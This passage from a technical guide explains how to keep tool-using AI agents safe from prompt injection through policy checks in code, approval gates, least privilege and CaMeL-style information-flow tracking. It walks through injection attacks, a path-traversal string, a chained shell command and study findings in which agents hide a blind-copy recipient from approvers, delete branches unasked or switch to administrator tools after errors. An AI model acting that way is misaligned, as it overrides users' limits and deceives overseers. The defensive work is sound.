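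A builder can combine the last two approaches by allowing an action only if both the agent and the user have permission for it. The insider's request would then fail. The attack through the bug report would also fail if the agent's own permissions covered only the public repository.

### Can one model check another?

In the seventh measure of LLM06, OWASP rules out letting a language model decide whether an action is allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors are less strict and suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. They recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a person only when the stakes are high.

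These positions are compatible if the second agent's review supplements the central policy check, which the agencies also require. Problems arise if a team reads the advice on moderate stakes as permission to let agents approve actions that the code would otherwise block. Suppose two models each wrongly approve 5% of harmful requests. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 0.25% of them. But if the same malicious document fools both models in the same way, the rate stays near 5%. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms" among other agents.

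The 2026 OWASP list also leaves some doubt about what should verify a model's output. To keep false output from causing wrong actions, it recommends separating the step that generates a claim from the step that acts on it, with a check in between. Citadelo doesn't say who or what should do the checking, while Infosecurity Magazine describes the model as verifying the claim. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database-software company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that verification has to happen outside the model for any agent that touches live systems.

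A second model can still be useful for questions that no simple rule can answer, such as whether a summary leaves out the most important email. It can also stop an action that the rules would have allowed. But letting it grant access is dangerous, because an attacker who fools it gains any access it can grant.

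## How is a privileged action moved out of the model and into code?

A model's tool request is only text until the harness acts on it. A builder can therefore let the model propose a privileged action while ordinary code decides whether the action happens and carries it out. The sequence has five steps:

1. The model proposes an action as structured data, giving the name of a tool and a value for each argument.
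2. The harness validates the form of the request. It rejects unknown arguments and values of the wrong type or length, and rewrites the rest in a standard form, so that two ways of writing the same file path look the same.
3. A deterministic check compares the user, the action, its target and its arguments with a policy. The answer is to allow the action, refuse it or get a person's approval.
4. If the action may go ahead, code that holds the credential carries it out.
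5. The code logs what happened and returns only the part of the result that the model needs.

The check runs after the model has written the arguments for a tool call, because the arguments often determine whether the action is harmful. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a checker that runs at this point and passes only the arguments it has checked to the tool. A system prompt cannot replace this check. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that the model may propose an action, but enforcement needs an independent control that can block the call.

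The model never needs to see the credential. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, a guide from the security-testing company NCC Group, recommends that the surrounding code add the user's session token to the request. The token also has to be kept in a separate process or service, where the agent's shell commands can't reach it.

Sensitive arguments need similar care. NCC Group advises that when a tool changes user accounts, trusted code should look up the user's ID instead of accepting one from the model. *Trident* (2026) applies this idea to payments. To pay a caterer, an agent looks up the company in a trusted vendor list. The policy then allows one payment, only to the account on that record, so an email that gives a different account number cannot redirect the money.

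### A tool that opens pull requests

A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to a repository, which someone can review before accepting it. The coding agent in the bug report example needs to open one in the developer's public repository. Suppose that repository is named `acme/photo-sorter`. The builder could write this tool:

```
REPO = "acme/photo-sorter"

function open_pull_request(request, session):
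    try:
        args = parse(request, allow_only = [title, description, branch])
        change = snapshot(session.workspace, args.branch)
        action = {user: session.user, do: "open_pull_request",
                  repo: REPO, args: args, change: change}
        decision = policy.decide(action)
        if decision == ASK and person_approves(action, expires = 10 minutes):
            decision = policy.decide(action, approved = TRUE)
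        log(action, decision)
        if decision != ALLOW:
            return "refused"
        token = vault.get_token(session.user, REPO)
        result = hosting_service.open_pull_request(token, action)
        log(action, result)
        return {number: result.number}
    on any error:
        return "stopped"
```

The model supplies a title, a description and the name of a branch, which is a separate line of changes in the agent's working copy of the code. The builder chose the repository in advance, and the user's identity comes from the login. `snapshot` copies the changes so the agent cannot alter them after the check. The vault, a separate service that stores credentials, issues a token with the developer's permissions for this one repository.

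Suppose the policy has four rules. The user must have permission to contribute to the repository. The branch name must begin with `agent/`. The changes may affect only the `src` and `tests` folders. A person must approve every pull request because the repository is public.

The table shows how the tool handles two requests. In the manipulated one, the hidden passage in the bug report has caused the model to include a settings file. The agent has no tool for reading private repositories, but the developer had left a copy of the file in the working folder.

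| Step | Honest bug report | Report with a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Title, description, branch `agent/fix-spaces` | Title, description, branch `agent/fix-spaces` |
| Form | Valid | Valid |
| Files changed | `src/open.py`, `tests/test_open.py` | `src/open.py`, `config/settings.env` |
| Policy | Ask a person, who approves | Refuse, because `config` is not a permitted folder |
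| Credential | Vault issues a token | Vault issues nothing |
| Returned to the model | Number of the new pull request | "refused" |

The model followed the hidden instruction, but the file stayed private. If the model had instead added a `repo` argument naming the outsider's repository, `parse` would have raised an error, because the tool has no such argument.

### Separating the decision from its enforcement

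In the pseudocode, `policy.decide` makes the decision and `open_pull_request` enforces it. Separating the two lets a company keep its rules in one place, test them without touching a live system and change them without rewriting every tool. It also lets the company protect the rules from the agent. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a checker that runs in its own process as the only route between the model and its tools, so the agent can't bypass it or edit its rules.

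Someone still has to write the policy. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that hand-written checks move the bottleneck from the model to the engineer who maintains them. *Trident* has a language model write the policy at the start of each task, before the agent reads any untrusted content. If the agent later makes a request that no rule covers, the request goes to the user, because sending it back to the model that wrote the policy would give the agent a way to influence its own permissions.

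Surapani and colleagues compare six places where code can enforce a decision. Code closer to the protected system is harder for the agent to bypass, but it has less information about the task, often only a valid credential. In the example, the harness has the developer's request for a bug fix, while the hosting service receives only a valid token and a request to open a pull request. They therefore recommend enforcing limits in several places.

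### Checking every call, and checking again downstream

The tool checks the policy each time the model requests a pull request, because an attacker can exploit a decision made at start-up and not checked again, as in the earlier customer support example. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) identifies "checked once, trusted forever" as a recurring root cause of security problems in coding agents. The task can also change during a run, and Surapani and colleagues note that a call valid as the first step may be invalid as the fiftieth.

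Even with a check on every call, a short gap remains between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) closes this gap by having the system that makes the change verify the approval in the same operation. If someone has replaced the approval in the meantime, the change fails.

The hosting service should also check the developer's permissions itself. NCC Group warns that a builder who adds a new tool can easily forget to include a check. If the tool uses a token with access to everything, anyone who can manipulate the model can then trigger the unchecked action, so the system "fails open". If the token carries only the developer's permissions, the hosting service still refuses anything the developer could not do, so the system "fails closed".

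The harness should also refuse an action when an error occurs. If it allowed actions whenever the policy service was overloaded and didn't answer, an attacker could bypass the policy by flooding the service with requests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that agents stop in uncertain situations and pass the problem to a human reviewer. The drawback is that an outage also stops legitimate work. If an error occurs after the hosting service has received the request, the pull request may already exist, so the code should look for it before anyone tries again.

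A refusal can also help an attacker if it reveals, for example, that a file contains passwords. *Causality Laundering* studies leaks through such denials. The pseudocode returns only "refused" and keeps the details in the log. This makes it harder for an honest agent to correct its request, so a builder might explain errors in the request's format but reveal nothing about data the agent isn't allowed to read.

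### Building a sound approval gate

The example policy requires a person to approve every pull request. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives two conditions for such an approval to be protective. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to exactly the action that runs. The second condition resembles a European rule for online payments, under which a customer's authentication code works only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

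A "yes" typed into the agent's chat may come from someone who isn't entitled to approve the action. Kodathala and colleagues describe an agent that asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and got it from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner. NCC Group recommends an approval button that works independently of the agent. OWASP suggests building the approval step into the tool that performs the action, so calling the tool by another route doesn't bypass approval.

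The person approving an action also has to see the action itself, not the agent's description of it. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a compromised agent sent a report to the user's boss with a blind copy to an attacker. The agent's description left out the blind copy, and all 15 language models acting as approvers accepted it. When trusted code built the description from the tool's actual arguments, it listed both recipients, and all 15 models refused. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often people would notice the difference.

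For the pull request, the approval screen should show the repository, a note that it is public, the full description and every changed line. Surapani and colleagues would also show the sources that influenced the request and let the person narrow it, rather than only approve or reject it.

An approval should cover only the arguments shown to the user. The code can store the approval with a digest, a short fingerprint of the request that changes if anyone alters an argument. It can also store the request itself and run that copy, as the pseudocode does by using the same `action` throughout. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) deals with a web page that switches the payee just after the user clicks "approve". The paper's defence compares the outgoing payment with the recipient and amount the user approved.

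Finally, an approval should work once and expire soon. Many software frameworks for building agents lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten, though they could not test every property in each. In four of the eight frameworks where they could test it, the action could change after approval. In five, an approval worked a second time if someone restored an earlier state of the run.

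An agent that keeps asking for approval may eventually get a careless yes, even from a person who catches most bad requests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested seven frameworks for a limit on approval requests per run and found none. It also simulated a compromised agent with a human reviewer as the only barrier, and the agent got a severe action approved in every run. When every request after the first in each task was automatically refused, the rate fell to 17%. These numbers depend on assumptions about how reviewers tire, but they support having a policy block the worst actions before requests reach the reviewer.

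### Three hard cases

A general shell tool can defeat the restrictions of a narrow tool such as `open_pull_request`, because a shell command with access to the token can bypass it. Checking the text of commands is unreliable. A rule that permits anything beginning with `git status` also permits `git status; ./upload.sh`, because the semicolon starts a second command. A harmless-looking command to run the tests will execute whatever is in the test files, which the agent may have just edited. According to *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026), researchers use the term "approval laundering" for an approval that lists the first command but not the effects that command triggers.

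A builder who needs a shell has to control its effects by running it in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network, and by keeping credentials outside the sandbox. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar solution for agents that operate a web browser. A system named ceLLMate checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where the effect of a click is visible. A rule about the clicks themselves would be almost meaningless, since a click can do anything from opening a menu to making a payment.

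Harmful text in a permitted field is harder to stop. The pull request tool has to accept a description, and a manipulated model could copy a password from the settings file into it. The request would still have the right form and affect only permitted folders. Code can search for known secrets. The checker in *The Claws in Plain Sight* also recognises altered versions that the builder registered in advance, but it misses arbitrary paraphrases.

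*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a similar limit in an experiment with a file-management agent. An external checker rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and the agent deleted no file outside its permitted area in 1,350 trials. But in 31 of 42 confused-deputy trials, the attack led the agent to delete files inside that area.

Whether a request is acceptable sometimes depends on what the user meant. If a developer asks an agent to delete the branches that the team no longer needs, code can check that a branch is in the right repository and that the developer may delete it, but not whether anyone still needs it. Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its own agents took initiative that the user had not intended. In one, an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. In another, an agent attempted to change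 a production database.

A builder can turn part of this question into a rule, such as refusing to delete any branch that has unmerged changes or was edited in the past 90 days. A person can decide the remaining cases, or the tool can keep deleted branches for a month so that anyone can restore them.

### A deterministic check can still be wrong

Aljumaily and colleagues wrote four checkers of increasing strictness and counted how many of 33 working attack variants each would let through.

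| Checker | Variants let through |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 of 33 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 of 33 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 of 33 |
| Permissions specific to the task | 1 of 33 |

All four were deterministic. The attack variants exploited differences between what a rule checks in an argument and what the argument does. For instance, a file-reading tool might accept any path that begins with `src/`. The path `src/../config/settings.env` passes that test, but the `..` leads back out of the folder. A hardened check works out which file the path points to before applying the rule.

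A check can also apply its rules correctly and still allow harm because a rule is missing or the check relies on false information. *Agenra* (2026) describes a checker whose core is backed by mathematical proofs, and acknowledges both problems. The checker cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy, and it will approve a message to the wrong person if an attacker has changed an address in a trusted directory.

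Aljumaily and colleagues also ran two small open models as agents. With the strictest checker, the larger model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, and the checker let through 7.7%. All of those came from one task, in which the model put a false statement in a report it had permission to write. The attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the checker, so these results are weaker evidence about a persistent attacker than the count of 33 variants.

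Good checks can also make an agent more useful. With the strictest checker, the smaller model completed 71% of its ordinary tasks, up from 50% with no defence, because the checker blocked unauthorised actions that the model proposed by mistake. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) likewise found that a few small checks on arguments and database records can raise an agent's success rate by preventing errors that would silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible to finish.

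### Should a second model judge the request?

A second model can assess requests that no simple rule can decide. It can also check every request, whereas people soon stop reading approval screens carefully. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model-based classifier assesses tool calls in place of a person. Anthropic made this mode the default on most of its subscription plans in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

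How well a judge performs depends heavily on its input. Kodathala and colleagues tested their 15 models on a range of attacks. The models caught 30% when given only the agent's description and 98% when given a summary that trusted code had built from the arguments. With the summary, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test material contained placeholders instead of real message text.

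Google's Chrome browser restricts the judge's input further. Google isolates the judge from untrusted content, and Google Cloud explains that it examines only the metadata of a proposed action, so an attacker's web page has little opportunity to manipulate it. But a judge given only the repository, branch and file names of a pull request would miss a password in the description. Including the description would let the judge find the password but also expose it to any instructions the attacker had put there.

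Measured error rates vary widely. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports Anthropic's results from March 2026, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in 10,000 real requests but missed 17% of 52 overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. After later tests with the AI safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic cut the miss rate on a separate set of attacks from 12% to 7%. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, though the agent's own resistance to injection may explain much of that result.

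Results were far worse in a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 81% of the actions that auto mode should have stopped went ahead. Many of them were risky changes made by editing files. These edits never reached the classifier, so a more accurate classifier would not have stopped them.

A judge is safest as an extra check that cannot override the policy. Auto mode relies more on the classifier, because its approval replaces a person's. That may be better than someone who clicks "approve" without reading, but a miss rate of several per cent is too high for the only check before an irreversible action. For the pull request, a judge could read the description and stop the request if it detected a password. If it missed the password, the developer could still spot it on the approval screen.

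## How small can an agent's permissions be made?

The pull request tool restricts only one action. An agent that does a whole job has many tools, and its builder has to decide how much each one can do, for how long and on whose authority. The builder can limit permissions at five levels: the list of tools, the individual call, its arguments, the data it returns, and whatever the agent delegates to other agents.

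### Where a builder can cut

The easiest way to reduce an agent's permissions is to give it fewer tools. The agent fixing the file-name bug has to read and edit code, run tests and open a pull request, so the harness can leave out any tool that deletes repositories or changes who has access to them. The harness also has to reject requests for the missing tools, because a manipulated model might guess a tool's name.

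Even a required tool is unnecessary for most of the run. The agent has no reason to open a pull request before it has changed any code, so the harness could withhold the pull request tool until the tests pass.

Limiting which tools an agent can use doesn't limit what it does with them. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, point out that a $500 spending limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user asked for a $100 payment. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three agent frameworks and found that they limit which tools the model can use, but none of them checks each call's argument values against the user's authority by default.

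A builder can also reduce what a tool returns. If the agent only needs to know whether a setting exists, the tool can answer yes or no instead of returning a file full of passwords. The harness sends earlier results back to the model at every step, so if the tool returned the file, an instruction that arrived an hour later could still get the model to reveal the passwords.

Finally, an agent may start a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job. If sub-agents inherit all of the main agent's permissions, a sub-agent that only looks up documentation on the web also gets access to the repository. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a harness for coding agents that sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before the model reads anything in the repository. When the main agent starts a sub-agent, it requests permissions for it, which cannot exceed that maximum.

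### Identity and expiry

An agent acting for a particular person should be able to do only what both it and that person are permitted to do. To make this possible, AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends passing the agent's identity and the original user's identity through every authorisation check. Some jobs, such as a nightly update of a program's components, have no user, so the agent's own permissions are the only limit on what it can do. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that a mistake in those permissions may do more damage than it would with a traditional automated account, because an agent can work across several systems in one job.

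Credentials should also expire quickly. A token that lasts ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. A short lifetime does little against an attack during the run, since an agent can download a repository in seconds.

Permissions can also outlast the need for them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. An agent could pass every check on Monday and still have access on Friday to a folder it needed only once. The harness should therefore revoke permissions when the job ends rather than wait for them to expire.

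### Permissions in combination

An agent can leak passwords only if it can both read the password file and send data out. A reviewer might approve each permission separately, even though together they make the leak possible.

An agent's blast radius is the worst result over all the sequences of actions that its permissions allow. If *S(P)* is the set of sequences that permissions *P* allow, and *D(s)* is the damage from sequence *s*, then:

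*B(P)* = the maximum of *D(s)* over all *s* in *S(P)*

Adding a permission can never reduce the worst damage an agent could do, but it can greatly increase it. Reading the password file and sending messages might each do no damage alone, but together they could cost £100,000. Adding up separate scores for each permission would therefore miss the danger. Checking combinations is laborious because 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting the different orders in which an agent could use them.

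Surapani and colleagues consider limits on combined permissions one of the main unsolved problems in the field. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes banning specific combinations, as well as capping permissions for each job role and using a classifier to narrow them to the task. A dangerous combination can also be spread across several agents. If one agent can read customer records and pass messages to another that can send email, the pair can leak the records. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations at the design stage, so that a company can redesign them or add approval gates.

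The table applies the definition to the bug report example. It assumes that the shell can read only the agent's working folder, where the developer has left a settings file containing passwords. It also assumes that whoever approves pull requests will miss something, because a worst-case estimate should not rely on the reviewer reading carefully.

| Permissions | Worst permitted sequence | Result |
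|---|---|---|
| Token for all 41 repositories; shell with internet access | Download the 40 private repositories and upload them to an outsider's server | Theft of all the private code, plus damage to any of it the developer can change |
| Token for the public repository only; same shell | Upload the settings file to the outsider's server | Theft of the passwords and whatever they unlock |
| Token kept in the vault; shell without internet access; pull request tool | Copy the passwords into the description of a pull request | The same passwords become public |
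| As above, with the settings file removed | Propose a fix that contains a backdoor | A compromised public program, if the developer accepts the fix |

Cutting off the shell's internet access barely changes the worst case, because the agent can also send data out through a public pull request. It does make theft harder, since the person approving the request would have to miss the passwords in it. Removing the settings file helps more, and doesn't hinder the agent if the bug is unrelated to the settings.

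### Rules based on what the model has read

Few builders will work through every sequence, so security writers have proposed simpler rules that depend on whether the model has read untrusted content. One rule, which David C finds attractive, lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. It comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

That rule works well for the bug report. Anyone can read the public repository, and on many hosting services anyone can propose a change to it, so an agent with only an outsider's privileges could still fix the bug but couldn't open a private repository. The rule works badly when a user wants to act on someone else's message. If a client emails to ask for a different meeting time, the assistant loses access to the user's calendar once it has read the email, because the client has no access to the calendar.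 The rule also requires the harness to identify who wrote the text, which is difficult if a colleague has pasted a stranger's message into a shared document.

In 2025, Willison warned about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, which he called the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these prevents an outsider from using injected text to steal the data. For example, an assistant could safely summarise a private inbox if it could send data only to its user. The trifecta is a poor guide to damage other than theft. A hidden instruction in a bug report could make an agent delete a branch and destroy a week's work, even if the agent had no way to send data out.

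Meta addressed this gap in its "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A job that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval. If the repository counts as a sensitive system, the agent that deletes branches has all three, so a person would have to approve its deletions.

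The Rule of Two allows an agent to change a sensitive system unsupervised as long as it reads only trusted text. Such an agent could still delete the wrong database after misunderstanding its user. The rule defends against prompt injection, so a builder needs other limits to guard against such mistakes.

### An agent's needs emerge during the task

Cutting an agent's permissions would be much easier if its builder knew in advance what it would need. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. But Alice has asked for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent then needs to read more email and post to Slack. One of the messages it reads contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

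Alice's list and the attacker's instruction both reach the model as text returned by a tool, and acting on either requires more permissions. A harness that refuses every increase would block Alice's tasks, but accepting them all would also grant the permissions the attacker wants. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) concludes that useful agents need authority that can change, but that more consequential changes should have to meet a stricter standard.

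There may not be a single smallest set of permissions. To find an invoice, an agent could get permission to read one folder in full or to search the titles in every folder. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which exposure is worse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem. It also notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, advises starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary.

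### Fixed rules, generated rules and just-in-time grants

Fixed rules suit an agent with a narrow, repetitive job, because a person can write and test them once. A general assistant would need rules broad enough for every task its users might give it, so researchers have built systems that set permissions for each task or grant them as needed.

For each task, Progent has a language model read the user's request and write a list of permitted tool calls, including limits on their arguments. Ordinary code blocks all other calls. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules, which a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares with the old ones. The change takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow no call that the old rules blocked. Any expansion requires approval. In the example, Progent can limit Slack messages to the user's own account without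 approval, but it needs approval to add permission to forward the inbox.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though they approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The initial rules alone reduced it to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before it read any untrusted text. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, which suggests that asking a person to approve them would not be very disruptive.

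*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sets permissions at each step. It labels read-only tools as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. While the agent is only reading, it can use all the low-risk tools. When it proposes high-risk calls, it gets only the tools it requested, and a second language model decides whether each call fits the progress of the task. The second model provides most of the protection against a direct attack, because the limit on tools doesn't stop a manipulated agent that requests only the payment tool. AgenTRIM therefore has the weakness of any design that lets a model grant access.

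AgenTRIM still reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 24.3% to 2.3%. Most of the remaining successes came from one attack that told the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM classified this as harmless reading, and the attack worked about half the time. In many real systems, a web request can also carry stolen data in its URL, so it can be dangerous to label a tool harmless because it "only reads".

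*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) grants permissions just in time. The agent starts with none and submits a plan. Ordinary code then finds the set of OAuth scopes (the units in which services grant access) that covers every call in the plan with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of operations it allows. The user can grant these scopes once, for the session or permanently.

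If an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying, the new plan requires permission to delete, and the user gets a chance to notice. MiniScope does not stop an attack that stays within a granted scope, such as one that changes the recipient of an email the agent is allowed to send. Its weighting of operations is also crude, since deleting a message counts the same as reading it.

Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes. The commercial models found the smallest sufficient set in 70% to 83% of cases, and the open models in only 20% to 34%. Human developers don't always find the smallest set either. Six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors the researchers examined requested more access than their listed actions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read actions, but its permissions covered 50 operations, including changing and deleting email,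 when 32 would have been enough.

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, authorises one operation with specific arguments rather than a whole tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase also receives the request, and a language model there translates it into a formula for the expected payment. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter the figure. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and asks the user about anything else.

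| System | When it sets permissions | Attack success | Task success without attacks | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Before the task, with updates | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same as with no defence | Not counted separately |
| AgenTRIM | At each step | 24.3% to 2.3% | 71.1% to 77.1% | Not counted separately |
| PAuth | From the user's request | 0 of 634 harmful calls accepted | All 100 tasks authorised | 0 of 100 tasks |
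| MiniScope | When a plan needs them | Not tested | Not tested under attack | User confirms 18% to 60% of requests |

The table doesn't show which system is best. The Progent and AgenTRIM studies used the same 2024 version of GPT-4o on the same benchmark, but 39.9% and 24.3% of attacks, respectively, succeeded against their undefended agents, so the set-ups must have differed. Newer models resist far more attacks without added defences. Progent still reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the more resistant models in its tests. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to get around Progent. These raised the success rate only slightly, but a determined attacker could try many more.

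PAuth's perfect score depends on strong assumptions: the user's request is unambiguous, the services adopt the system, and their models translate each request correctly. A request to do whatever Alice's email says, for example, would give a bank little to check a payment against. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause extra questions rather than harmful payments, because PAuth rejects anything it doesn't recognise.

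### Do agents choose the weaker tool?

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether builders can offer a model both weak and powerful tools and rely on it to pick the weakest one that works. The test covered 11 models and 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each lower-privilege tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would have worked.

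Six models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the weaker ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Early use of powerful tools became more common when weaker tools failed. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had.

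In one scenario, a user asks an agent running on a small Qwen model to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returns a message that it is briefly unavailable and should be retried. The agent instead uses an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules. This completes the task, and the user might never notice. The study counts this as a failure even after two weaker tools have returned errors. A person under pressure might do the same, but an attacker who could cause such errors might be able to push an agent towards its most powerful tools.

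Telling the models to prefer weaker tools and to retry before escalating helped, but less so once tools began to fail. General safety training was unreliable. One model became much better at refusing harmful requests, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically against over-privileged tool use worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0% with little loss of general ability. That rate is still far too high to rely on training as a safeguard, so the harness should withhold the more powerful tool until a deterministic check or a person confirms that the agent needs it.

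### Do tight limits make agents useless?

*The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied how developers handle the risks of agents. Reducing those risks often meant limiting the characteristics that made the products agents, including their autonomy, their use of tools and their freedom to pursue open-ended goals. If a company has to remove all of these, it could write an ordinary program instead.

How much task success an agent loses depends on how the builder restricts its tools. AgentDojo includes a simple defence that picks a set of tools before the task starts and removes the rest. In Betser and colleagues' tests, this defence reduced task success from 71.1% to 62.8%, whereas AgenTRIM raised it to 77.1%. Some of AgenTRIM's gain came from its running summary of the task, which helped the agent avoid repeating calls, so the restrictions may not have made the agent more capable. When the researchers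 labelled every tool high-risk, task success fell substantially. AgenTRIM also takes about 1.85 times as long as the undefended agent and costs twice as much.

These benchmarks consist of short tasks with a known set of tools. An engineer investigating an outage may not know which of 50 systems is at fault, and an agent doing this work would be much less useful if it had to ask permission before looking at each one. A builder could let the agent read as widely as the investigation needs, but block its internet access and require approval for changes. Some of the data may still be too sensitive to show to a model at all.

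Permissions are hardest to minimize when an agent's job is to act on strangers' requests. A customer service agent that issues refunds has to read untrusted messages and spend the company's money. Its builder can write code that checks that each order exists, caps automatic refunds at £50 and allows at most 200 a day. A fully manipulated agent could then give away up to £10,000 a day, and the company can decide whether the time the agent saves is worth that risk.

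## Can an agent be designed so that untrusted text cannot steer its actions?

The limits on the refund agent cap what a manipulated model can give away, but a stranger's message can still influence every refund it requests. Some designs aim to remove that influence, and David C points builders to two 2025 papers about them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced a system named CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, describes six designs based on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. This is achievable for tasks that a model can plan in advance, but only partly for open-ended work such as debugging.

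### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. On its own, this pattern doesn't stop untrusted text from changing the data passed to those tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so a hidden instruction in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

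CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each value came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

1. The privileged model, or planner, receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that calls the tools.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the tools' results in variables, and the planner never sees what they contain.
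3. When the program needs something from free text, such as a name or a date, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value made from several others carries the restrictions of all of them.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that examines the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call.

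In the example, the attacker isn't allowed to read the document, so the policy check would fail and the interpreter wouldn't send it.

Computer scientists call this kind of tracking information-flow control. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two common types of label, integrity labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted and confidentiality labels that mark it as public or secret. A more detailed confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Alice, Ben and Carol may read one file, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both.

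### Following the bug report through the program

Suppose the developer asks an agent with this design to fix bug 31 and says that the fix should change only one file. The planner, which has not seen the report, might write this program:

```
report = read_report(31)
path   = quarantined("Which file causes this bug?", report)
code   = read_file(path)
fix    = quarantined("Correct the bug in this code.", report, code)
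open_pull_request("Fix bug 31", path, fix)
```

The outsider's hidden instruction tells the model to name `config/settings.env`, the file of passwords in the developer's working folder, and to copy its contents into the fix. If the quarantined model follows the instruction both times, the variables end up like this:

| Value | Contents | Influenced by | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report` | The bug report and the hidden instruction | Outsider | Anyone |
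| `path` | `config/settings.env` | Outsider | Anyone |
| `code` | The passwords | Outsider and developer | Developer only |
| `fix` | A copy of the passwords | Outsider and developer | Developer only |

The repository is public, so the policy for `open_pull_request` allows only changes that anyone may read. Only the developer may read `fix`, so the interpreter refuses the call. The label depends on what the model read, not what it wrote, so it also covers a translated or encoded copy, which a search for known passwords would miss. The private repositories are also safe, since the program contains no call that opens them and the hidden instruction cannot add such a call. All this assumes someone has labelled the settings file as private.

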